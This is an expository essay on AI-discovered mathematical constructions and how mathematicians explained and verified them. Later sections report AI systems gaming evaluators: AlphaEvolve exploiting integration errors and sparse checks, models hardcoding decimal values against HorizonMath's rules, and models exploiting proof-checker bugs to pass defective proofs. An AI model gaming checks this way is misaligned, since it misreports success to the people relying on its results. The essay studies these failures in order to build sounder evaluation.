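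Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's functions as "highly irregular" and plot them without giving a formula. They report that Damek Davis tried several other optimisation methods and couldn't improve on AlphaEvolve's value. They suggest this may be because the best functions are so irregular. Later records show that AlphaEvolve's function was not optimal. The best proven lower bound is only 1.28, so nobody knows how much further the peak can fall.

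In a related problem, the score measures resemblance to a flat block, and a perfect block would score 1. AlphaEvolve set a record of 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps, which Georgiev and colleagues say is difficult even to plot. EinsteinArena agents reached 0.962214 with 100,000 steps and 0.962643 with 400,000. The score is still rising with the number of steps, so each function may only approximate something else. Before looking for a formula, one would want to know whether the shape converges as the steps become finer.

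An irregular shape can also come from a flaw in the evaluator. In their first experiment, on another autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It eventually proposed highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the numerical integration and received impossibly high scores. A formula based on the arcsine distribution still gave the best known bound for that problem. The peaks in the table aren't affected by such errors. When a function has equal steps, the distribution of the sum consists of straight segments, so its peak is at one of finitely many corners and the evaluator can calculate it without approximating an integral.

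### Gadgets that prove theorems without an explanation

Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find small networks for proving general theorems about hard problems. One of these problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient method to exist. The researchers wanted to know how close an efficient method could be guaranteed to get to the best division.

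The standard argument uses a gadget, a small network with weighted links. Researchers start with another problem already known to be hard and replace each of its conditions with a copy of the gadget. They design the gadget so that its best division has a higher total weight when the condition holds than when it fails. A method that always came close enough to the best division would therefore solve the original problem. An existing proof turns the gap between the two weights into a bound for networks of every size.

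AlphaEvolve's gadget has 19 nodes, and some of its links weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. It lowered the bound from 0.9883 to 0.987, which is a stronger result because it means that guaranteeing even 98.7% of the best value is NP-hard. A brute-force check tries all 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to assign the nodes to four groups. AlphaEvolve made the check about 10,000 times faster, which let it test larger gadgets, but the team verified the final ones with the original brute-force program.

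Nagda and colleagues call this method "lifting". People can use the general result without understanding the finite object it depends on, as with small matrix-multiplication schemes, and the theorem doesn't explain the gadget's strange weights.

The team also looked for Ramanujan graphs with unusually large cuts. Ramanujan graphs are networks that resemble random ones in a precise sense. Earlier computer searches had found examples with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found some with up to 163. These graphs give lower bounds on how hard it is to certify certain properties of random networks. With a better algorithm that people developed without AI, the upper and lower bounds now agree to within the third decimal place, which nearly settles the question.

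### Why might an object resist explanation?

The object may be only a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it but a very different object is better. This was true of the 593 spheres. A record can also last a long time without being the best possible, as the 840 spheres did for 55 years. An upper bound close to the record is the best evidence against this possibility. The bounds for random networks leave very little room for better graphs, while those for the autocorrelation problem leave a great deal. Without such a bound, independent searches that reach the same object from different starting points provide some evidence. Agreement among the agents on EinsteinArena is weaker evidence because they can all copy the current leader.

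Searches can also miss a pattern that would lead to a better object. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The aim is to minimize the square of the number of members divided by n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the old record of 2.6571 until Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical algebraic construction. It then reached 2.6390, which agents on EinsteinArena had not improved on by May 2026.

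The record itself may also have a pattern that nobody has noticed. Some signs of one are easy to check for, such as symmetries, inner products close to simple numbers, or a close match with a known arrangement. The inner products revealed the structure of the 594 spheres, and a match with a new arrangement explained most of the 841. But a negative result rules out only the pattern tested. Takhanov's program for detecting quaternionic structure found none in the kissing arrangement of the Leech lattice in dimension 24, which is highly structured and known to be optimal.

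Finally, the best object may be irregular. Gabriele Nebe, a mathematician at RWTH Aachen University, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the best kissing arrangements in some dimensions may have no symmetry, and that there may be "no good way to find them". Proving this would require showing that an arrangement is the only optimal one and that it has no symmetry. Even then, it might have a short description that doesn't rely on symmetry. None of the irregular packings, kissing arrangements or functions above has been proved optimal, so it is too early to conclude that any of them has no explanation.

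## How were the constructions found by general AI models in 2026 explained?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs and score what the programs build. In 2026, two general language models found important constructions without such a search. An internal OpenAI model found one about distances between points in the plane, which came with a proof for infinitely many sizes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a single polynomial map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, and at first hardly anyone could see where the map had come from. Mathematicians explained both constructions within weeks, often with help from AI.

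### Counting unit distances

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives nearly 2n.

Erdős got more pairs from the grid by counting those at a longer distance that occurs in many directions, then shrinking the grid until that distance was 1. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. This gives nearly 8n pairs.

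The 16 directions come from factorising 65 = 5 × 13 using complex numbers. If we write the point (a, b) as a + bi, the square of its length is (a + bi)(a − bi). The two primes factorise as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives four possible products, each of length √65, and quarter-turns of these give all 16.

A third suitable prime, such as 17, doubles the number of directions to 32, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid needs about 17 times as many points. Repeating a prime adds fewer directions than using a new one, so each further doubling needs a larger prime and therefore a larger increase in the number of points. Erdős's method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for a constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent falls towards 1.

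Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof, and raised the prize to $500 around 1995. The best upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

### More directions from the same primes

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the conjecture. For arbitrarily large n, the model's construction arranges n points so that at least n^(1 + ε) pairs are exactly distance 1 apart, where ε is a fixed positive number.

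Using a larger number system gives more directions from the same primes. Suppose coordinates can include multiples of √3 as well as whole numbers. Then 13 equals both 3² + 2² and (2√3)² + 1², so the distance √13 occurs in new directions. In this system, 13 has four prime factors instead of two. They form two conjugate pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives four products instead of two.

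Each point in the larger system depends on four whole numbers instead of two, which roughly squares the number of points. The number of choices for each prime is also squared, so the exponent stays about the same.

This is progress because n has grown without needing a larger prime. If we keep enlarging the number system with the same primes, n goes to infinity and the exponent doesn't fall. Terence Tao gives a rule of thumb in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. The exponent is about 1 + log 2/log T, where T is the typical size of the primes. T has to grow with n in Erdős's grid but can stay fixed in OpenAI's construction.

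Numbers such as a + c√3 can be arbitrarily close together, so any region of the plane contains infinitely many of them. The proof therefore also limits the size of each number's conjugates, which in this example we get by changing √3 to −√3. Only finitely many numbers meet all the limits. The numbers form a regular lattice when written with f complex coordinates, one for each pair of conjugates. The final arrangement in the plane uses only one of these coordinates.

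The proof also uses a number system in which a number of absolute value 1 has absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Adding such a number to a lattice point moves each coordinate by exactly 1. If the original point's coordinates are all at most R − 1 in size, the new point's coordinates are all at most R, and the two points are a unit distance apart in the plane. The number of points is at most a constant to the power f, and the number of pairs is at least another constant to the power f. The exponent depends on the ratio of the logarithms of these two numbers, so f cancels. Making the second constant larger than the first and then letting f grow is therefore enough.

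Two effects work against this. Factorisation into primes may not be unique in large number systems, and some combinations of factors don't correspond to any actual number. The lattice can also become too sparse. OpenAI's proof controls both effects with Golod–Shafarevich towers, a known way to build ever larger number systems in which these losses grow no faster than a constant raised to the power f. The primes can then supply enough directions to outweigh the losses.

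### What people changed in OpenAI's proof

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, wrote a companion article to the announcement, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. It gives a shorter proof that they checked themselves, followed by personal reflections. They report that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation.

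Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, made the main simplification. The AI's proof used many different primes and had to balance their number against the losses. After reading it, Sawin realised that one prime is enough if its factors appear with high powers. The companion article gives an example with the prime 101. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also couldn't tell why the model had built its towers from extensions of degree 3, when degree 2 is slightly simpler. The only clue was a line in the model's reasoning about possible "nuisances".

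The short proof gives an exponent of 1 + ε, with ε about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, because its parameters only just satisfy the necessary condition. The extra factor n^ε then doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin used number systems with many small primes to get a much larger ε in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reports it as 0.014. By early July, according to Tao, the record was 0.03583, while the upper bound still allows values up to 1/3.

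Even with the July record, the new arrangements would not look better than Erdős's grid at sizes a computer can test. Going by the leading terms alone, the grid has more unit distances until n has about 110 million digits. An evaluator that counted unit distances in sets of a few thousand points would not have scored the new construction higher, so the proof was needed to recognise it as an improvement.

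Most of the ideas were already known. Alon and colleagues trace one key step to an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and note that others had used the same kind of tower for error-correcting codes and sphere packings. The new step was to let the degree of the number system go to infinity in this problem.

The companion article also quotes the model's reasoning, including the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." But OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a rewritten summary, so it is weak evidence of how the model reached the idea.

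Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, yet nobody found the construction before the AI did. Most experts expected Erdős to be right, so they had spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman, another author of the companion article, told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. The MAA similarly credits the AI with assuming that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known methods. These explanations are plausible, but people proposed them after the event, and nobody has tested them.

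### A missing step between Erdős and OpenAI

Tao's post of 3 July placed the new construction on the same scale as the old one. It also included a third construction, which someone had found with Anthropic's Mythos model after OpenAI's announcement. This construction enlarges the number system by adding square roots of ordinary primes, which requires much less theory than Golod–Shafarevich towers.

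| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the number system | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | grows | fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | grows | grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI | fixed | grows | n^(1 + c) |

The Mythos construction gives fewer unit distances than OpenAI's, but it makes OpenAI's easier to understand. Tao imagines a history in which someone found the Mythos construction first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's grid, and later improved it with Golod–Shafarevich towers. He wrote the post as an exercise for himself, and disclosed that AI tools had given him initial summaries of the arguments and explained some of the algebraic number theory.

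Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also found a one-page disproof of a more precise form of the conjecture, in which the constant c in Erdős's formula can't exceed some fixed value. A Lean proof, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, confirms the disproof.

Within about two months, people had turned the proof into a general technique with a name and applied the idea to other problems. Tao mentions a paper by Cosmin Pohoata that calls adding primes "horizontal amplification" and raising the degree "vertical amplification". *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) adapts an older construction by Imre Ruzsa to number systems of this kind.

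### The Jacobian conjecture and its counterexample

The second construction is a counterexample and not an extremal object, but its explanation is unusually well documented.

A polynomial map in three variables takes a point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the nine partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is one-to-one near that point, meaning that no two points close to it have the same image.

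In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. In two variables, for example, the map (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and its inverse is (x, y − x²). The Jacobian conjecture is that such an inverse exists for any number of complex variables. This is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial with a non-zero constant derivative is linear.

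Alpöge announced a counterexample on X on 19 July 2026, in a post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as very casual. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who date the post to 20 July, note that it credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The three coordinates of the map F are:

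- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere. But F sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't have an inverse. A person can check all this by hand, and proof assistants confirmed it almost at once.

### How large was the miracle?

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published on his blog on 21 July, Tao writes that the bare formula looks like a "massive miracle". The map's three polynomials have degree at most 7, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must vanish. This gives 1,329 equations, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients that can be adjusted to satisfy them. (An early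 version of the post gave these figures as 1,299 and 120.) On this count, a brute-force search for such a map seems hopeless.

The map is less surprising than the count makes it look, because F has a symmetry. If we multiply x by a number λ, divide y by λ and divide z by λ², the three coordinates of F are multiplied by 1/λ², 1/λ and λ. Most monomials would break this pattern. Maps that follow it, with coordinates of degree at most 7, 6 and 4 as in F, have 20 coefficients to choose and 23 equations to satisfy.

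A system with more equations than unknowns usually has no useful solution, so this still needs an explanation. But the problem is now small enough that a person with the right pattern in mind could hope to solve it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen also found simple properties that explain which monomials appear, but they left explaining the coefficients as an open problem.

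### Tao's explanation with cubic polynomials

Tao's account explains the coefficients too. It starts with the product of a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et², where s and t are variables and a to e are complex numbers:

LQ = ac s³ + (ad + bc) s²t + (ae + bd) st² + be t³.

This multiplication turns five numbers into four. A typical cubic of this kind has three different linear factors. Any one of them can be L, and the product of the other two is then Q. Such a cubic can therefore be split in three ways, which is why three points have the same image.

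Doubling L and halving Q leaves their product unchanged, and Tao removes this unwanted freedom by fixing the resultant of L and Q, a²e − abd + b²c, at 1. The resultant is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root. Multiplying L by λ and dividing Q by λ multiplies the resultant by λ, so exactly one λ brings a nonzero resultant to 1.

Fixing the resultant leaves a four-dimensional set of pairs (L, Q), which matches the four coefficients of the cubic. It also makes the map locally one-to-one. L and Q share no root, so a small enough change to their coefficients can't move the root of L to where a root of Q was. Among nearby pairs, the cubic alone therefore determines which root belongs to L.

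Tao now has a map that is one-to-one near every point but three-to-one overall. However, the Jacobian conjecture is about ordinary space, and this four-dimensional set isn't equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao solves this by intersecting the set with a hyperplane, which means requiring the cubic's coefficients to satisfy one linear equation. Apart from symmetries, there are three kinds of hyperplane that avoid the origin, corresponding to cubics with three distinct roots, a double root or a triple root.

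The double-root kind works. One example is to require the coefficient of s²t to be 1, which leaves two conditions:

- ad + bc = 1
- a²e − abd + b²c = 1

If a is not zero, then a, b and c determine d and e. If a is zero, the conditions become bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c both equal 1, while d and e can be anything. For every value of a, the solutions therefore form a copy of a two-dimensional plane. Tao shows that these copies fit together smoothly as a approaches zero, and gives polynomial formulas for all five numbers in terms of three free ones. The full set of solutions therefore has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. The cubic's three remaining coefficients give Alpöge's map, apart from rescaling.

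We can now read F term by term. The variable x is a, and the factor 1 + xy, which occurs again and again in the formula, is b. The point (−1/4, 0, 0) represents the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factorises as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The three points that F sends there correspond to the three factors:

| Point | L |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) |

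The argument also shows why the 1,329 equations all hold. If a complex polynomial map is one-to-one near every point, its Jacobian determinant is never zero, and a complex polynomial that is never zero must be constant. The non-constant terms in the determinant must therefore cancel, and no calculation is needed to show this.

One step still relies on calculation. Tao says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why a hyperplane of the double-root kind turns the set into ordinary space. When a is zero, the two conditions on b and c have degrees 2 and 3, so they could have had up to six solutions, but they have only one, which Tao calls a key miracle. He disclosed using an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

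### An infinite family and a picture with tangents

By the time Tao's post appeared, the counterexample was already known to belong to an infinite family. On 20 July, the day after Alpöge's announcement, A. Gallagher published an explicit map in three variables for every whole number d from 3 upwards. Each map has a constant determinant, and a typical point in its image comes from d different points. Alpöge's map is the case d = 3.

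Three days later, D. Speyer explained the family with a picture that needs little more than school geometry. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives a detailed account of it. The picture uses a map that takes a point on a curve and a position along the tangent there, and returns the point at that position. Two tangents to a parabola pass through each point outside it, so for a parabola the map is two-to-one there. Other curves have more tangents through each point.

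Alpöge's map comes from the curve of points (4w − 3w², w² − w³), where w varies. The tangent at the point for w has direction (2, w), so moving along it by γ takes us to

(4w − 3w² + 2γ, w² − w³ + γw).

A typical point (X, Y) lies on three tangents, one for each root of w³ − 2w² + Xw − 2Y. Rescaling the variable turns this cubic into Tao's, so choosing a tangent in Speyer's picture is the same as choosing a linear factor in Tao's.

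The tangent map is not yet a counterexample because its determinant, 2γ, is zero on the curve itself, where two of the tangents merge. The last step adds a third variable and changes coordinates before and after the map so that all the factors of γ cancel, leaving a constant determinant. Two points that would have merged on the curve go off to infinity instead, where the Jacobian conjecture's condition does not apply.

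This picture makes the infinite family look natural, since a curve of higher degree can have more tangents through each point. But the last step involves division, so the result is a polynomial map only if the curve's coefficients meet certain conditions. Gallagher's construction meets them for every d.

### Extensions to more variables

Any counterexample in three variables gives one in four if we add a fourth coordinate that the map leaves unchanged. In a paper he posted on 30 July and revised on 4 November, Gao therefore investigated whether there are counterexamples that don't arise in this way. He replaced Speyer's curve with surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and built two examples in four variables and two in five. He proved that none of them is a three-variable counterexample with extra unchanged coordinates, even after polynomial changes of coordinates. However,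 one of the five-variable examples turned out to be a new four-variable map with one unchanged coordinate added.

Gao states that the main idea and framework are his own. Claude Fable 5, the model used to find the original counterexample, also helped with the proofs and the writing of this generalised explanation. Codex later helped to check and revise the paper, including its results on which maps are equivalent.

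Other mathematicians extended the result without using its explanation. In *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (26 July 2026), Meng and Yang needed only the map and its two verified properties. The Hessian conjecture says that if a polynomial's matrix of second derivatives has a constant non-zero determinant, then the map given by the polynomial's first derivatives has a polynomial inverse.

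A standard trick turns F into a counterexample with six variables by multiplying each coordinate of F by its own new variable and adding the three products. Meng and Yang then removed one variable, z, leaving five, by a method that works because z never appears in F to a power higher than 1. The smaller polynomial is also a counterexample because two of the three points with the same image have the same z, 13/2. The conjecture was already known to hold for up to three variables, so only the case of four variables remains open. Meng and Yang credit ChatGPT Pro with helping them find the method, and they used ChatGPT Pro and Claude to write the programs that checked it.

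The original Jacobian conjecture is still open in two variables. The tangent construction needs its third variable to cancel the factors of γ, so it doesn't settle that case.

### Could someone have found the map by hand?

Arno van den Essen has worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985 and wrote a standard book about it. He wanted to know how someone could have found the counterexample without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (12 September 2026) gives an answer that uses only basic algebra.

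Van den Essen starts from the fact that if a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its coordinates can be a product of two simpler polynomials. One can therefore look for a counterexample by choosing a coordinate that does factorise and trying to complete the map. For two variables, the simplest candidate is x + x²y = x(1 + xy), but a theorem from 1955 rules it out. For three variables, he tries x + x²y + x³z and assumes that z appears only to the first power in the other two coordinates.

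The determinant is then a quadratic polynomial in z. Its z² and z terms must vanish, and its remaining term must be constant. At each stage, van den Essen makes the choice he considers simplest. For the z² term, he chooses coefficients u³ and xu², where u is a polynomial still to be determined. For the z term, he chooses u = 1 + λxy. Making the last term constant requires (3λ + 2)² = 0, so λ = −2/3. The resulting map has determinant −1/9 and is the same as Alpöge's apart from rescaling.

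This derivation shows that elementary methods could have produced the map, but not that anyone would have found it. Van den Essen began by looking at Alpöge's answer, after a former student, Stefan Maubach, pointed out that its third coordinate factorises. He admits that completing such a coordinate would at first have seemed too much to hope for. Each "simplest choice" is also easier to make for someone who knows that the calculation will succeed. The derivation explains less than Speyer's picture, because it doesn't show why the final equations have a solution.

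### The debate over who explains AI proofs

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wrote in a guest post on Tao's blog that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) quote this remark approvingly in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. They also report Tao's complaint that people who get a result by prompting an AI often can't answer questions or give talks about it. In his view, such results lead to fewer seminars and collaborations and bring fewer newcomers into a field. Chuma and colleagues propose a type of computer memory as part of the remedy, but two of them work for the company that sells it.

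The Jacobian counterexample fit Sanderson's remark on the day it appeared, but within four days there were an infinite family of counterexamples and two good explanations. AI tools helped with several of the follow-up papers, so AI may speed up explanation as well as discovery. But experts had good reason to study this counterexample, because the conjecture was famous and the formula fits in three lines. They also had good reason to study the unit distance proof, which OpenAI asked leading mathematicians to write about. A long AI proof about an obscure question may not attract experts.

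Some mathematicians go further than Sanderson. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the real product of mathematics was always human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were only byproducts. Tao similarly argues in a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, that people who solve a problem also cite earlier work, record where they got stuck and become better mathematicians. An AI, he says, can reach the stated goal without doing any of this.

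Meng and Yang's paper partly counters these worries, since it built on the Jacobian result without depending on anyone's understanding of it. But Gallagher's and Gao's results did depend on knowing the mechanism, and they go much further towards showing how many counterexamples there are.

Another reply is that mathematicians have long neglected exposition. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the profession gives its best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and looks down on those who explain. If so, AI has made an old weakness more visible, and the profession could respond by giving more credit for explanations. Mathematicians have started to discuss such changes. In October 2026, 32 of them met at Harvard to make recommendations, which the Harvard CMSA summit organizers published as *Proofs and Prompts* (2026). One of their five working groups dealt with how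 to evaluate, produce and share research.

People also disagree about how well AI can explain its own results. One chapter of Sanderson's interview with Dwarkesh Patel is titled "Good writing requires theory of mind that AI still lacks". In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem an AI had solved was more positive. He was impressed by how well the AI seemed to understand the proof, and it gave him useful feedback while he worked out his own. But this took so long that he fell behind on other work, and he worries about what will happen when a flood of such proofs arrives.

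## Can a score show that a construction has been understood?

Ellenberg describes a neural network that scored well after learning almost none of the concept behind its task. The task was to calculate the Möbius function, which is 0 for any whole number with a square factor larger than 1, such as 12 = 4 × 3. Every other number is a product of distinct primes, and the function is 1 if there is an even number of primes and −1 if there is an odd number. For example, it is 1 for 15 = 3 × 5 and −1 for 105 = 3 × 5 × 7.

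The network learned from examples and did much better than chance, but it had only learned to answer 0 for multiples of 4. For every other number, it chose 1 or −1 at random. This strategy is right for all multiples of 4, which are a quarter of all numbers, and for half of the 61% of numbers that have no square factor. In total it is right about 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a program that always answers 0.

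Learning more squares would raise the score without solving the problem. Suppose a network only has to detect whether a number has a square factor, and it learns to recognise multiples of 4, 9, 25 and 49. It would be right for 98% of numbers. But the concept involves the squares of infinitely many primes, and the network would have learned only four of them. Ellenberg describes such a case as accuracy near 100% with 0% of the concept learned.

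A construction's score has the same weakness, because it covers only the cases that someone has tested.

### From average scores to formal proofs

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve's evaluator averages a program's scores over many sizes. A good average shows only that the program did well on those sizes taken together, and tricks that work only at small sizes can raise the average. In work by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction of planar Nikodym sets and improved on it slightly, but the improvement came from heuristics that happen to work well for small primes.

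A better test is to run the program at sizes that played no part in the search, because stored answers don't help there. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath*, which announced the collection, explains that some problems need a construction for every whole number n. No program can check every n, so solvers submit an algorithm, and Epoch AI runs it on values of n that are too large for a search and have no known construction.

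One such problem concerns books, which are groups of triangles that share an edge. For each n, the algorithm must build a network of 4n − 2 nodes that contains no book of a certain size, while the network formed by its missing edges contains no book of the next size up. Epoch AI calls success on the test numbers strong evidence of a general solution. Such success isn't proof, because an advantage can fade beyond the tested sizes, as it probably does for AlphaEvolve's sum-product sets.

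A closed form gives a more precise prediction, which researchers can compare with computed values, as Georgiev and colleagues did with the formula for their three-dimensional Kakeya sets. The comparison means less if someone fitted the formula to the same values. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so it can match any four sizes, and testing it requires a fifth.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, use a similar test for formulas that give a single number. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, accepts a formula if it matches the known value to 20 digits, or to as many as are available. In one problem, the number is an integral from a calculation in physics, about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

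Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ extends the factorial function to fractions. This agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show where the formula comes from. The paper also gives a short derivation, which rewrites the integral until it becomes the second derivative of a function with a known formula. For formulas without a proof, Wang and colleagues say that a match is best regarded as a strong conjecture.

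A written proof, if correct, covers every case, but people have to check it. The First Proof project tested AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions in the project's second round, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Experts can miss subtle mistakes, and they have to repeat the review for every new system.

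A formal proof removes most of the doubt about correctness. On 20 July 2026, Ramos and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. They verified that the Jacobian determinant is constant, that three points have the same image, that the derivatives in the calculation are the true partial derivatives, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. They then extended the counterexample to every dimension from three upwards by adding unchanged coordinates.

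A machine-checked theorem covering infinitely many dimensions existed the day before Tao published his explanation. The theorem gives no hint of where the map came from or why its determinant is constant. Even extending the result to all those dimensions takes no insight into the map, because it leaves the extra coordinates unchanged.

A computer checks that a formal proof matches its formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem that uses the word "density", which has several meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Boldt (2026) reports in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that language models have also found bugs in proof checkers and used them to get defective proofs accepted.

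### Programs that exploited the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One cause was checking a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of these points but −1 halfway between them. Another cause was relying on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

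Even a correct evaluator can guide a search badly. The team found that the search sometimes moved toward trivial solutions, so they had to design the score to discourage these. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, they scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting how many touched. This made the search faster and more successful, but the score no longer directly measured what they wanted to know.

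HorizonMath has a similar problem with formulas. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, submitted 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the benchmark's rules against shortcuts, such as writing the decimal value into the code or finding it by numerical root-finding. GPT-5.4 Pro submitted 43 such answers. Wang and colleagues use another language model to detect these shortcuts, and they acknowledge that it may miss some or reject valid answers.

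Adamczewski and Bloom guard against cheating in formal proofs, where a submission could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial or add the conclusion as an axiom. Their checker compares the statement and every definition it uses with a trusted copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. These measures help ensure that the theorem is true, but they aren't designed to test whether anyone can explain it.

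### What current benchmarks reward

In *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) gives models 69 construction problems from 14 families. A valid object's score is its size divided by the size of a reference object, or the inverse if smaller is better. Scores have no upper limit, so a better object always scores higher. Of the references, 30 are published records and 39 come from simpler algorithms. Without tools, no model beat any of the 30 records.

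Zhang also plots how quality changes as problems get larger, which comes closer to measuring generalization. But a model submits a separate answer for each size, so it could use a different trick each time. With code and web access, GPT-6 Astra averaged 99.8% of the published records. But models with web access may be able to copy published constructions, and a copy earns the same score as a construction the model found itself.

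The table compares the main benchmarks. *IMProofBench* (2025) has mathematicians grade written proofs on research-level questions, although it also checks some follow-up answers automatically.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Exam | a valid object, with more credit for a better one | GPT-6 Astra scored 91.9 without tools, where 100 means matching the references on average |
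| HorizonMath | a record-breaking object, an object with required properties, or a formula that matches a number | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13 of 113, including 7 with known answers |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | an answer that passes a custom program and that a mathematician then confirms | no percentage scores |
| IMProofBench | a complete written proof | GPT-5.4 solved 49% |
| First Proof, second round | a written proof that referees accept | 7 of 10 problems had a passing answer |
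| FrontierMath Erdős | a Lean proof or disproof | GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 and four other models none |

None of these benchmarks gives separate credit for explaining why a construction works. First Proof comes closest, because its referees considered exposition and novelty as well as correctness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) also accepts proofs that experts have reviewed, while FrontierMath: Open Problems accepts only answers that a machine can check.

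Checking general rules by machine has proved difficult. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection because its programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough (*FrontierMath*, 2026). One was about surfaces with many singular points, and the other required an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing can untie a given knot. According to the announcement, both required an answer that covers infinitely many cases. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the collection is biased towards concrete objects and algorithms.

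FrontierMath Erdős requires general proofs, and one of its problems concerns an extremal construction. The goal is to choose n whole numbers so that no two different groups of them have the same sum, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ work, and the best earlier construction reduced the largest number to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if n is large enough.

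Its proof gives no information about how large n has to be. Thomas Bloom, who selected the benchmark's problems, later reinterpreted the proof in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. The disproof cost $405, over the limit of $300 per problem, so it didn't count towards the model's score.

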